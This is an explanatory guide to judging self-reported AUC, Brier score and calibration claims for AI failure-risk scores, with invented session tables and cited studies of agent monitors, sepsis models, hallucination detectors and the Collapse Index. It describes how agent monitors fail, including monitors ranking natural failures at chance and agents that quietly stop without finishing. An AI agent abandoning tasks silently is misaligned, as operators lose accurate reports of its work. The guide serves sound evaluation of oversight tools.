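# How to judge self-reported AUC, Brier score and calibration error in single-author AI safety frameworks

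## What such a claim says and how its numbers are produced

A risk score for AI failure is a number computed from telemetry, the signals an AI system produces while it runs, such as error messages, response times, the system's confidence in its answers and the text it outputs. A good score is higher when failure is more likely. With a reliable score, an operator could stop the system or hand its work to a human before a serious failure. Such scores are most appealing for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks through a series of calls to software tools. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, points out that the usual safeguard, a second language model that judges every step, costs more than the agent.

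Many such scores come from one person, who names the score, builds a framework around it and publishes it in a preprint (a paper put online before peer review), a code repository or a forum post. One example is *The Collapse Index*, a post about measuring how models fail under harmless changes of wording. Usually the same person collected the data, designed the score, decided what counts as a failure and ran the test. The evidence consists of a high AUC, a low Brier score and a low ECE.

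Single authorship is no evidence against a result. Dubey released the code, the recorded runs and a checksum for every file. Mullett (2026) tested his own warning pattern in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* and accepted no detector. But one person made all the choices behind the figures, and readers depend on that person to disclose them. Some authors disclose very little. According to the model card for the *ARF Risk Scoring Model*, a tool for deciding whether to approve changes to computer infrastructure, the model computes a calibrated failure probability from telemetry. The card contains no test results, and the core software is proprietary.

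### The terms

AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, with a failure coded 1 and a non-failure 0. ECE, or expected calibration error, is the average gap between predicted and observed failure rates across groups of similar predictions. Lower is better for both the Brier score and ECE.

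AUC measures only discrimination, which is how well a score ranks failures above non-failures. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed failure frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the cases with a predicted 10% chance of failing should fail. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration. Halving every predicted probability would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but would make well-calibrated predictions far too low.

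The base rate is the share of cases in a given population that fail. Held-out data are cases the author did not use to build, tune or choose the score.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an author operates an AI agent and keeps its logs. The logs cover 160 runs, each lasting from start to shutdown. The runs contain 2,000 sessions, each one task for one user. Of these sessions, 100 failed, a base rate of 5%, and all 100 failures occurred in 8 of the runs. The author computes a risk score for every session, reports an AUC of 0.94, a Brier score of 0.030 and an ECE of 0.02, and claims that the score predicts AI failure. The write-up includes no details of how the author labelled the sessions or whether any were held out.

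The runs average 12.5 sessions, so eight runs of average length would hold about 100 sessions. If the eight bad runs were that long, nearly every session in them failed. The failures would then be closer to eight independent events than to a hundred, perhaps because each bad run had a broken tool or a faulty setting. The three headline figures would not show this.

Real data are often grouped in the same way. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for catching agent failures early, includes a set of 660 runs that come from 165 tasks, each attempted by four different models. Treating the 660 runs as independent would make the results look more precise than they are, so *CatchBench* calculates its error margins by resampling whole tasks, keeping all four attempts together. The invented author would likewise have to resample whole runs.

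### From log to headline

The author first chooses what to log and on which system. Dubey recorded a numerical summary of the text at each step, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and operational facts such as delays and errors, over 2,823 agent episodes. In a separate part of the study, a simulator generated the telemetry without a language model, and the monitor reached an AUC of 0.872. Dubey doesn't base any claims about deployment on that figure, because the simulator had the failure patterns built in.

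Next, a formula combines the signals into a score, using weights that someone has to choose. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a framework for insuring agents, rates every action by a weighted sum of several kinds of risk. It then scores the session by blending the average rating with an average over the riskiest actions. An S-shaped curve with two adjustable constants converts this score into a probability of failure, and fitting those constants requires cases with known outcomes. The Brier score and ECE require this conversion because they are computed from probabilities, while AUC works on any score.

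Each case then needs a failure label, which records whether it counts as a failure. The author chooses the labelling rule and whether to wait for failures or provoke them. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, provoked them with adversarial test questions, or traps, and found defects in 41.79% of 10,000 turns. He warns against reading that as a failure rate in production. Dubey injected most of the faults in his study, for instance by corrupting what a tool returned. In 30 further episodes he injected nothing, and 11 still failed, seven because the agent quietly stopped without finishing. On these natural failures the monitors, which were not recalibrated, ranked no better than chance (AUC 0.31 to 0.42).

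The author also decides whether and how to split the data. They can hold out random sessions, whole runs or everything after a certain date. If they hold out nothing, they test the score on the same cases that shaped it. In the invented example, holding out sessions is very different from holding out runs, because sessions from the same bad run tend to look alike.

The author chooses which cases to pool when computing the metrics, and this choice affects the result. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor using only fixed properties of the task, known before the agent had done anything, reached an AUC of 0.841 on held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks. That is within the range reported for systems that monitor each step the agent takes. Some tasks are harder than others, so when an author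 pools easy and hard ones, a predictor gets a higher AUC for telling them apart, even if it can't detect that a particular attempt is failing.

Finally, the author chooses which number to headline. Besides the poor figures on natural failures, Dubey's study contains AUCs of 0.885, 0.794 and 0.527, from different models and different ways of fitting the monitor. Dubey reported the poor results on natural failures in the abstract, where a less careful author could have given only the 0.885.

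### Four claims under one headline

"This score predicts AI failure, AUC 0.94" can mean any of the following:

- The score fits these logs. It separates failures from non-failures in data the author already has.
- The score predicts new cases from the same system.
- The score works on other systems, with other models, tools or users.
- Acting on the score reduces harm.

Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the next. The hypothetical author mentions no held-out data, so he has supported only the claim of fit. To show that the score predicts new cases, he would need to test it on sessions he didn't use to build it, preferably from runs he didn't use either.

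Transfer to other systems is a harder test. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and applied it to an agent built on another, Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks and tools. The AUC was 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy episodes. After recalibration on the Llama agent's own data, the AUC rose to 0.885. The method worked on the second model only once it was recalibrated, so anyone who wants to use such a monitor would first need to collect healthy runs from their own system.

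Whether a high score goes with a higher or lower chance of failure can depend on the domain. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, failures on software tasks tend to go with risky or unresolved tool use. In customer-service tasks, an agent can fail by doing too little because a policy blocks it, so a high score can go with a lower chance of failure. The framework therefore refits the link between score and probability for each domain.

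Predicting failures accurately does not guarantee that acting on the predictions will reduce harm. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, a language model acting as a critic predicted failures with an AUC of 0.94, the same figure as in the invented example. When the critic's predictions triggered interventions, one model's performance fell by 26 percentage points, while another's hardly changed. An intervention can disrupt work that was going well, and the AUC doesn't measure how often this happens.

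Dubey raised task success from 52% to 73% by rolling back flagged runs and rerunning them. In his control, rerunning without any hint recovered 16% of failures, compared with 45% when the agent was told which check it had failed. But the flags came from fixed checks, such as recomputing a total from the figures the agent had received, and not from the statistical monitor, so the gain is good evidence for the checks but very little for the risk score. In a smaller trial of 25 episodes, where the monitor's own alarms triggered the retry, the retry helped with only one of five kinds of injected fault.

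Task success and harm are also distinct. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, calls for separate evidence on the probability of failure, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the size of the resulting loss. It also accounts for harm that occurs without a technical failure, through misuse or through behaviour the designers intended.

### What recent frameworks offer as evidence

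Some authors publish frameworks without test results and say so openly. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) treats risk as a set of hidden states in a system's data, hardware and models, which a monitor infers from the system's behaviour. Banerjee and Raju prove many theorems about properties such as detection delays and false alarms, each under stated assumptions, and write that they have not yet validated the framework experimentally on large AI systems or benchmark data. Their worked example, a medical information assistant, ends in a risk rating of 0.977 for the assistant's data sources. They make clear that this rating is calculated from assumed inputs, though out of context it could be mistaken for a finding.

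*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) breaks expected loss into the probability of failure, the probability that a failure turns into harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They work backwards from that loss to a failure probability of about 0.98, assuming a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that failure becomes harm. A single case chosen because it was a disaster cannot test a probability, and they don't present it as a test. They leave validation to future work, which they say would require more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, and a count of the deployments from which the incidents came.

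*Causal-Audit* (Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2026), which has four authors, presents much more evidence. It aims to predict when statistical methods for inferring cause and effect from time series will give unreliable answers, so the system that fails is statistical software, not an AI agent. On 100 held-out datasets, its four risk scores had AUCs of 0.952 to 0.985, ECEs of 0.031 to 0.045 and Brier scores of 0.068 to 0.092.

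All of those datasets were generated for the paper, from ten families of artificial data. When two families were kept out of the fitting and used for testing, the AUC fell from 0.974 to 0.918 and the ECE rose from 0.039 to 0.067, which is still respectable. The paper discloses that the framework's diagnostics and thresholds were chosen after exploring the full collection, including the later test cases, so the held-out test covers the fitted numbers but not the design. On 21 outside test cases, the framework's advice to proceed or abstain matched expectations every time, but calibration figures could not be computed because those cases had no failure labels. These results are good evidence that the scores predict new cases from the same generator, and some early evidence that the advice also holds for outside cases.

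Bousetouane, of ProofAgent.ai and the University of Chicago, reports an AUC of 0.98 for an index of whether an agent is ready for release. He computed the index from 25 test turns per configuration and decided pass or fail on ten different turns, so the score and the outcome come from separate evidence. However, both sets of turns come from his own testing software, and he tested only twelve configurations. Eight failed and four passed, which makes 32 pairs of one failure and one pass. The index orders 31 pairs correctly and ties on one, which counts as half, so the AUC is 31.5/32, or 0.98.

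A reader can do this sum because Bousetouane printed all twelve rows, which few authors do. The rows also let a reader check his comparison with simpler scores, where he gives an AUC of 0.80 for the part of the index that measures the agent's behaviour. In the printed table, every passing configuration scores at least 96 on that part and no failing one scores above 52.04, so its AUC on those rows is 1.00, slightly better than the full index's.

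## How failures are defined and labelled

AUC, Brier score and ECE all compare a score with a record of which cases failed. If that record is wrong, or covers something other than the failures a reader cares about, the metrics are misleading, and the reader can't tell this from their values.

A model's AUC can depend on how the outcome is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), on 198,494 hospital encounters. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The three definitions gave 2,366, 5,832 and 3,881 cases, respectively. An author could truthfully report only the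 0.94. AI failure usually has no official definition, so the author writes one.

### Circular labels

The easiest way to get a high AUC is to compute the score and the label from the same quantity. For example, an author who thinks instability leads to failure might build a score from error rates, then label a session as failed when its error rate passes a threshold, because the error rate is already in the logs.

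The table lists ten invented sessions, separate from the 2,000 in the running example. The score is 0.8 times the percentage of tool calls that returned an error, plus 0.2 times a slowness rating from 0 to 100. The author's rule marks a session as failed if at least 30% of its tool calls returned errors. The last column shows whether the user did not get what they asked for, which the author never checked.

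| Session | Errors (%) | Slowness | Score | Failed by the rule | Failed the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 52 | yes | no |
| 2 | 45 | 70 | 50 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 25 | 90 | 38 | no | no |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 26 | yes | no |
| 5 | 15 | 60 | 24 | no | no |
| 6 | 20 | 30 | 22 | no | no |
| 7 | 5 | 80 | 20 | no | yes |
| 8 | 10 | 40 | 16 | no | yes |
| 9 | 0 | 50 | 10 | no | no |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 | no | no |

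The rule labels three sessions as failures and seven as non-failures, which makes 21 pairs. The score orders 20 of them correctly, so the AUC is 0.95. If the labels are based on what happened to the users instead, the same scores order only 10 of 21 pairs correctly, and the AUC is 0.48. Session 1 ran into many errors but retried and finished the job, while session 7 had almost no errors but delivered the wrong file.

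Held-out data would not expose this overlap, because the same rule would label the new sessions and the AUC would stay near 0.95. The author needs a label from another source, such as the user's verdict or a check of the finished work. The overlap is harder to spot when one quantity has two names, for instance when an "instability index" counts retries and the author also detects "loss of coherence" by counting retries.

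*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* tests its insurance prices against losses calculated partly from its own risk score, and documents this openly. Fixed rules combine the risk score with the customer's assets and contract terms to give an expected loss in dollars. The framework then sets prices using the risk score and the expected loss, and compares them with the losses that the rules produced. On real coding runs, for types of customer left out of the fitting, the pricing error is 69% to almost 100% lower than with a flat price. Some of that improvement is built in, because the risk score helps determine both the prices and the losses. The risk score's AUC of 0.637 on 5,000 real coding runs is much less impressive but probably more informative. The paper acknowledges that its dollar labels don't come from insurers' claims and that its results are not final rates.

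Most overlaps between score and label are partial like this one. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what labelling errors do to an AUC in general. They studied scores that estimate how unsure a language model is of its answer, which researchers test by whether the scores pick out wrong answers. Let *a* be the share of "non-failure" labels that are right and *b* the share of "failure" labels that are right. If, among cases with the same true outcome, the errors are unrelated to the score, their formula reduces to:

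measured AUC = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With *a* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.80, a true AUC of 0.94 would be measured as 0.83. Careless labelling of this kind makes a good AUC look worse, so it can't explain a suspiciously high one. But if the labelling rule tends to mark high-scoring cases as failures by mistake, its errors are correlated with the score, and the measured AUC will be higher than the true one.

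### Warning or detection

A claim that a score "predicts failure" implies that the score rises before the failure causes damage. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the start of the failure, so an author can compute it only if the label includes a start time. Suppose a tool breaks at step 10 of a 40-step session and the author scores the finished session. Thirty steps come after the break, so the score is high because the session has already gone wrong. This score is useful for detecting a failure nobody has noticed, but presenting it as a warning is a form of data leakage, because an operator at step 9 would not have had the signals from those later steps.

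Even a widely used product can give little warning. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which covered 145,885 encounters in two emergency departments, the first version's alerts had a median lead time of zero minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the second version raised an alarm before onset in 62% of sepsis cases, with a median lead time of two hours.

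An alarm also has to come before people would have noticed the problem anyway. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* measured how much earlier the model's second version raised an alarm than clinicians first responded on their own, such as by ordering antibiotics. When the model was right, its median lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across four sites. For an AI agent, the alarm would be compared with the moment an operator sees an error message or a user complains.

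Some of a score's apparent predictive accuracy can come from the actions of people who already suspect a problem. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before anyone had ordered a lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the AUC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Similarly, a monitor that reads an agent's logs could pick up an operator's first attempts at repair.

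When operators act on a monitor's alarms, the logged outcomes no longer reliably measure how accurate those alarms were. Suppose a monitor flags 50 sessions, 40 of which would have failed, and the operator prevents 30 of those failures. The log now contains 50 alarms and 10 failures, so a monitor that was right 80% of the time appears to be right 20% of the time. If the operator instead stops all 50 sessions and the author counts every stopped session as a failure, the monitor appears to be right 100% of the time.

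Alarms can also increase the number of recorded failures, because people look harder at flagged cases. Tuttle and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if someone had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alarm might prompt a doctor to order both. In their study and in Dutta's, however, the model ran silently. The software stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, so the alarms couldn't alter the record. A developer could also run an agent monitor silently for a few weeks.

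### What counts as one failure

The 100 failures in the running example came from only eight runs, so a score that responds to whatever went wrong in a run gets credit for it about a dozen times. Overlapping time windows also multiply failures. If a monitor scores the last ten minutes of telemetry once a minute, a momentary crash falls inside ten successive windows, and labelling each window counts that crash as ten failures.

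The choice of unit can change the AUC as well as how precise it looks. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the same sepsis model on the same 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. With one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86. When they evaluated the predictions hour by hour, based on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC averaged 0.62.

Much of the gap comes from which score the first method uses for each patient. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. False alarms from earlier in a septic patient's stay are therefore not counted. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days, so they had less time to reach a high score. Nobody could choose scores this way in practice, because it requires knowing when sepsis will begin. When Tuttle and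 colleagues also muted the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as hospitals often do to spare staff repeated alarms, the AUC fell to 0.53.

The gap isn't always so wide. Dutta and colleagues, whose model had been trained on their own hospitals' data, got 0.89 per encounter and 0.84 per prediction under the research definition. Tuttle and colleagues don't consider either unit right for every purpose. An operator can use a per-run figure to judge whether the score ever flags the runs that go bad, and a per-prediction figure to judge whether the alarm now on the screen deserves attention. The invented author should report both, along with how many of the eight bad runs the score flagged before their first failed session.

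### Point adjustment

For several years, researchers in time-series anomaly detection, which looks for abnormal stretches in streams of measurements, used the wrong unit when counting detections. Their usual metric was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged points that are really anomalous) with recall (the share of anomalous points that the detector flags). Before computing it, most researchers applied point adjustment, which credits the detector with every point in an anomalous stretch if it flagged any of them. They reasoned that one alarm is enough to bring an engineer.

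Long stretches are easy to hit by accident. In a series of 1,000 points with one anomalous stretch of 100, a detector that flags 5% of points at random will flag about 5 points inside the stretch and 45 outside, for an F1 of 0.07. The chance that it hits the stretch at least once is over 99%. With point adjustment, the 5 hits become 100 while the false alarms remain at 45, and the F1 rises to 0.82.

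Kim and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), showed that this happens on the field's standard datasets. On SWaT, a set of recordings from a water treatment test plant, random scores had an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it. On WADI, from a water distribution test plant, they had 0.965 and 0.109. The adjusted F1 scores were as good as those of the best published methods.

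Evaluators now use several replacements for the point-adjusted F1. Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which credits a whole anomalous stretch only if the detector flags at least K% of it. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports the point-adjusted F1, alongside the plain F1 and a figure that covers every K from 0 to 100. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) counts each anomalous stretch as one event, however long it lasts, and can also require detection within a set number of steps, which makes the score depend on lead time. Volume under the surface (VUS) measures blur the edges of each anomaly by varying amounts and average the results. VUS-ROC is based on the ordinary AUC, and VUS-PR is based on precision and recall.

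Lyu (2026) tested these replacements with skill-free detectors in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, a single-author preprint with released code. In the main test, on 250 series with one anomaly each, Lyu counted how often a skill-free detector came within 10% of the best of six real ones. With a single attempt, this happened on at most 11% of the series for any of the replacement metrics. With the best of 41 attempts, it happened on 60% of the series under VUS-ROC but only 8% under VUS-PR. A series with one anomaly has, in effect, one positive case, so a skill-free detector's AUC can land far from 0.5 by chance, and the best of many attempts will be high. An author who tries forty formulas on eight bad runs has a milder version of the same problem and should report how many formulas were tried.

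A metric can also be corrected for chance. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that wider blurring raises VUS even for a random detector. It borrows a correction from clustering research that subtracts the score expected by chance, then divides the result by the gap between a perfect score and the chance score. If chance gives 0.60, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.20/0.40, or 0.5.

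### Who applies the label

Labels can come from the author, an automatic rule or a language model acting as judge. An author's hopes for the results may bias the labels. Rules are consistent and easy to apply, but they usually measure a stand-in for failure. Research on hallucinations, the fluent but false answers that language models sometimes give, shows that a poor stand-in can make results misleading.

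Many hallucination detectors got their good results on answers labelled by ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors on answers from the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of 3,600 to 4,150 questions each. They labelled the answers once by ROUGE, with a cut-off of 0.3, and once by asking another model, GPT-4o mini, whether each answer was correct.

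For Mistral, the average AUC of each of the six detectors fell under the judge's labels. Eigenscore, which compares the model's internal states across several answers to one question, fell from 0.817 to 0.656. Semantic entropy, which measures how much such answers differ in meaning, fell less, from 0.782 to 0.712. For Llama, the average AUC fell for three detectors and rose for the other three.

The paper's headline drop of "up to 45.9%" is for perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. On one question set, its AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 45.9% relative to the lower figure but 31% relative to the starting AUC. Since chance is 0.5, the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The headline therefore hardly exaggerates this case, but this case is the worst of 36.

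To check the judge, three people each labelled 200 Mistral answers. By their labels, 40% of the answers that ROUGE had marked as wrong were wrong, compared with 74% of those that the judge had marked as wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on ordinary answers.

Length explains part of the inflation. Answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) scored below the ROUGE cut-off whether or not they were true. Eigenscore also closely tracks length, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 for the two models. Eigenscore and the ROUGE labels therefore shared a bias, the situation Santilli and colleagues describe. In one test, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the facts, and an AUC rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

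Both groups prefer a language-model judge to word overlap for labelling answers, but they disagree about whether length is a real sign of error. Janiak and colleagues found that average answer length still had an AUC of about 0.72 under the judge's labels, close to that of some elaborate detectors. Santilli and colleagues, who tested four models and used one further question set, found that length ranked last under a judge's labels.

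The way a test set is built can also reveal its labels. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods across twelve models and six collections of text. A crude measure of text similarity, with no access to the models' workings, scored almost perfectly on widely used benchmarks. Under controlled conditions, most established methods performed near chance. Only two classifiers, both trained on the models' internal states and one of them the authors' own, consistently did better.

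Using a language model as the judge creates a risk of circularity again if the same model also produces the risk score. Santilli and colleagues warn that the model's mistakes as a judge are likely to match its mistakes as a predictor, which could inflate the AUC. They had four people label each of 450 answers and found that judge models agreed best with the human labels, but they still recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

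### What a sound label needs

The author should write down and date the definition of failure before computing any scores. The definition should cover what counts as a failure, when the failure begins, whether the unit is a session or a run, and how to treat sessions that someone stopped. An author who settles these points afterwards can try several versions and keep the one with the best AUC, perhaps without noticing.

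The people who label failures should judge the agent's finished work without seeing the risk score or, where possible, the error counts that go into it. Researchers should also measure the predictors without inappropriate knowledge of the outcome. PROBAST+AI, a tool for assessing studies of prediction models, checks for this, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting Among Surgical Patients*, a review that used it.

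A second person should label the same cases independently. In the audit for *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a second expert saw the suggested labels and accepted 295 of 300 unchanged. Accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at the same one alone, so this is weaker evidence than the agreement among the three annotators in *The Illusion of Progress*, who worked independently.

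Those annotators had a kappa of 0.799. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It is much more informative than percentage agreement when failures are rare. If two people each marked 5% of sessions as failures at random, they would agree on 90.5% of sessions, so 95% agreement would give a kappa of only (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.47.

The invented author could have two people label the sessions without seeing his scores, and publish the definition, the kappa and both sets of labels. He could then compute the AUC separately for each labeller to show how much the 0.94 depends on who did the labelling.

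## AUC: what it measures and how it misleads

You can compute an AUC by counting correctly ordered pairs, as in the earlier table of ten sessions, or by measuring the area under a curve. The next table sorts seven more invented sessions by risk score. Three of them failed. Like the earlier ten, these sessions are separate from the 2,000 in the running example.

| Score | Outcome | Non-failures it outranks | Failures flagged so far | Non-failures flagged so far |
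|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | failed | 4 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 70 | fine | | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 60 | failed | 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 40 | fine | | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 30 | failed | 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 20 | fine | | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 10 | fine | | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

Three failures and four non-failures make 12 pairs. The failure has the higher score in 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 of them, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75.

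AUC is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. An operator using a score picks a threshold and flags every session at or above it. The last two columns show the results as the threshold drops from 90 to 10. The ROC curve plots the share of failures flagged, on the vertical axis, against the share of non-failures flagged, on the horizontal axis. Each of the four non-failures adds a strip under the curve that is 1/4 wide, and the strips are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1 high. Their total area is 3/4, the same 0.75 as before.

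*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists, who were using the curve to compare types of scan. The equivalence holds for any distribution of scores.

### Order without probabilities

A high AUC is no evidence that a model's probabilities are right, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change its AUC, but doctors who relied on them would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. The real model also underestimated risk in 894 women, though less severely. Its AUC was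 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

### The margin of error

An AUC computed from a few failures could easily have come out differently. Hanley and McNeil gave a formula for its standard error, the typical size of this chance variation:

SE = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*F* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*N* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*F* × *N*)}

Here *A* is the AUC, *F* the number of failures and *N* the number of non-failures. *Q*₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen failures both outrank a randomly chosen non-failure, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one failure outranks two non-failures. An author can calculate both from the data. A reader who has only the AUC can approximate them as *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*), which usually makes the standard error slightly too large. In Hanley and McNeil's example, someone rated 109 brain scans, 51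 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale. The AUC was 0.893, with a standard error of 0.032.

In the running example, an AUC of 0.94 from 100 failures and 1,900 non-failures has a standard error of about 0.017. The usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 0.91 to 0.97. But this assumes the 100 failures are independent. If each run counts as one case, there are only 8 failures and 152 non-failures, and the standard error is about 0.06. The interval then runs from 0.82 to above 1, though an AUC can't exceed 1. For a high AUC from a small sample, statisticians use an asymmetric interval.

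The true uncertainty probably lies between these two figures, depending on how alike the sessions within a run are, and the author can estimate it by resampling whole runs. To reduce it much, the author needs more bad runs. Logging ten times as many good runs (1,520) with the same 8 bad ones would lower the standard error only from 0.0588 to 0.0585.

### Easy non-failures

An AUC can also be high because most of the non-failures are easy to recognise. Suppose that 1,520 of the 1,900 healthy sessions in the running example were automatic health checks, which took one step and had almost no chance of failing. Every failed session ranks above every health check, so the AUC against the health checks is 1. Against the 380 healthy sessions in which the agent did real work, the AUC is only 0.70. The overall AUC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of healthy sessions in each group: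 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.94.

Removing healthy sessions at random would leave the AUC about the same, but removing the health checks would cut it to 0.70. An operator who wants to know which working sessions are in trouble needs the lower figure. The author can find it by calculating the AUC separately for each kind of session, or by comparing failures only with non-failures on the same task.

### A baseline on the same cases

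AUC depends heavily on the mix of cases, so a value of 0.94 means little alone, and comparing it with a figure from another dataset can mislead. It is much better to compare it with the AUC of a simple baseline on the same cases. For an agent, the baseline could be the number of error messages, the session length or the task type. For a text classifier, it could be the model's own confidence. If the number of error messages also gives an AUC of 0.94, the framework ranks the cases no better overall than that count does.

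Detecting a small difference between two AUCs takes large samples when each method is tested on separate cases. Hanley and McNeil calculated that if two methods have true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90, a study needs 176 failures and 176 non-failures for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both methods on the same cases requires fewer cases, because an unusually easy set raises both AUCs and so has less effect on the difference between them. Their follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), shows how to use the correlation between the two AUCs to reduce the standard error of the difference.

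Suppose a count of error messages has an AUC of 0.92 on the invented author's 2,000 sessions, 0.02 below that of his risk score. If the two AUCs came from separate samples, the gap would have a standard error of 0.025 and could easily be luck. If they come from the same sessions and have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.008 and the gap is probably real. But the 0.008 again assumes 100 independent failures. With only eight, the standard error is 0.029 even when both AUCs come from the same sessions.

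The usual paired test today is DeLong's. Under each score, it calculates the share of non-failures that each failure outranks and the share of failures that outrank each non-failure. It then works out the standard error of the gap between the two AUCs from how these shares vary together. Authors have little excuse for leaving out a margin of error, since standard statistics software calculates one. Stata's *roctab* command, for example, uses the DeLong method by default. The standard test treats cases as independent, so the invented author would do better to resample whole runs and recompute the gap each time.

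### Score direction and the Collapse Index

An AUC far below 0.5 usually means the score ranks cases well but in reverse. If a score has an AUC of 0.17 and there are no ties, a failure scores higher than a non-failure in only 17% of pairs and lower in the other 83%, so reversing the score gives an AUC of 0.83.

Reversing a score is fair if the author knew beforehand which direction it should run. An author who picks the direction after seeing the labels has fitted the score to them, and could never report an AUC below 0.5. Dubey's monitors had AUCs below 0.5 on natural failures, and reversing their scores would not make them successful, because a high score was supposed to mean trouble and an operator would have had no reason to read it the other way.

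The Collapse Index shows how much the direction can matter. Alex Kwon of Collapse Index Labs introduced it in *Collapse Index (CI)* (2025) as a measure of hidden instability. It compares a model's predictions before and after harmless changes to the input, such as typos and paraphrases. Kwon tested it on a model that sorts AG News articles into four topics, using 500 articles and four variants of each. The model misclassified 46 of the 500. According to *Structural Retention Index (SRI)* (2025), the Collapse Index detected errors with an AUC of 0.874 and "vastly outperforms confidence alone", which had an AUC of 0.171.

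Confidence should be high when a model is right, so it has to be reversed to serve as a measure of risk. An AUC of 0.171 is consistent with a fairly good confidence signal that nobody reversed. Reversing it gives 0.829. Even if Kwon had already reversed it, the ranking would be just as informative, because the model would then be consistently more confident when wrong. Either way, the index's lead over confidence is 0.045, not 0.703.

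That 0.045 lead is within the margin of error. With 46 errors and 454 correct answers, the Hanley-McNeil standard errors are 0.034 for the index and 0.038 for reversed confidence. If the two AUCs were uncorrelated, the 95% margin on the gap would be about 0.10. Pairing narrows that margin, but the gap would be statistically significant only if the correlation exceeded about 0.8. Kwon later described both signals as discriminating strongly on AG News, which fits an AUC of 0.829 much better than 0.171.

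The Structural Retention Index is a companion score for how well a model's decisions hold up under the same changes. Kwon reports that it equals one minus the Collapse Index and also has an AUC of 0.874, and presents this as equal discriminative power. The AUCs have to match once both scores point the same way, because subtracting a score from one only reverses the order of the cases. The companion score therefore adds no independent signal. High retention is good, so without a reversal its AUC would be 0.126. Kwon must have reversed retention to get 0.874, but apparently did not do the same for confidence.

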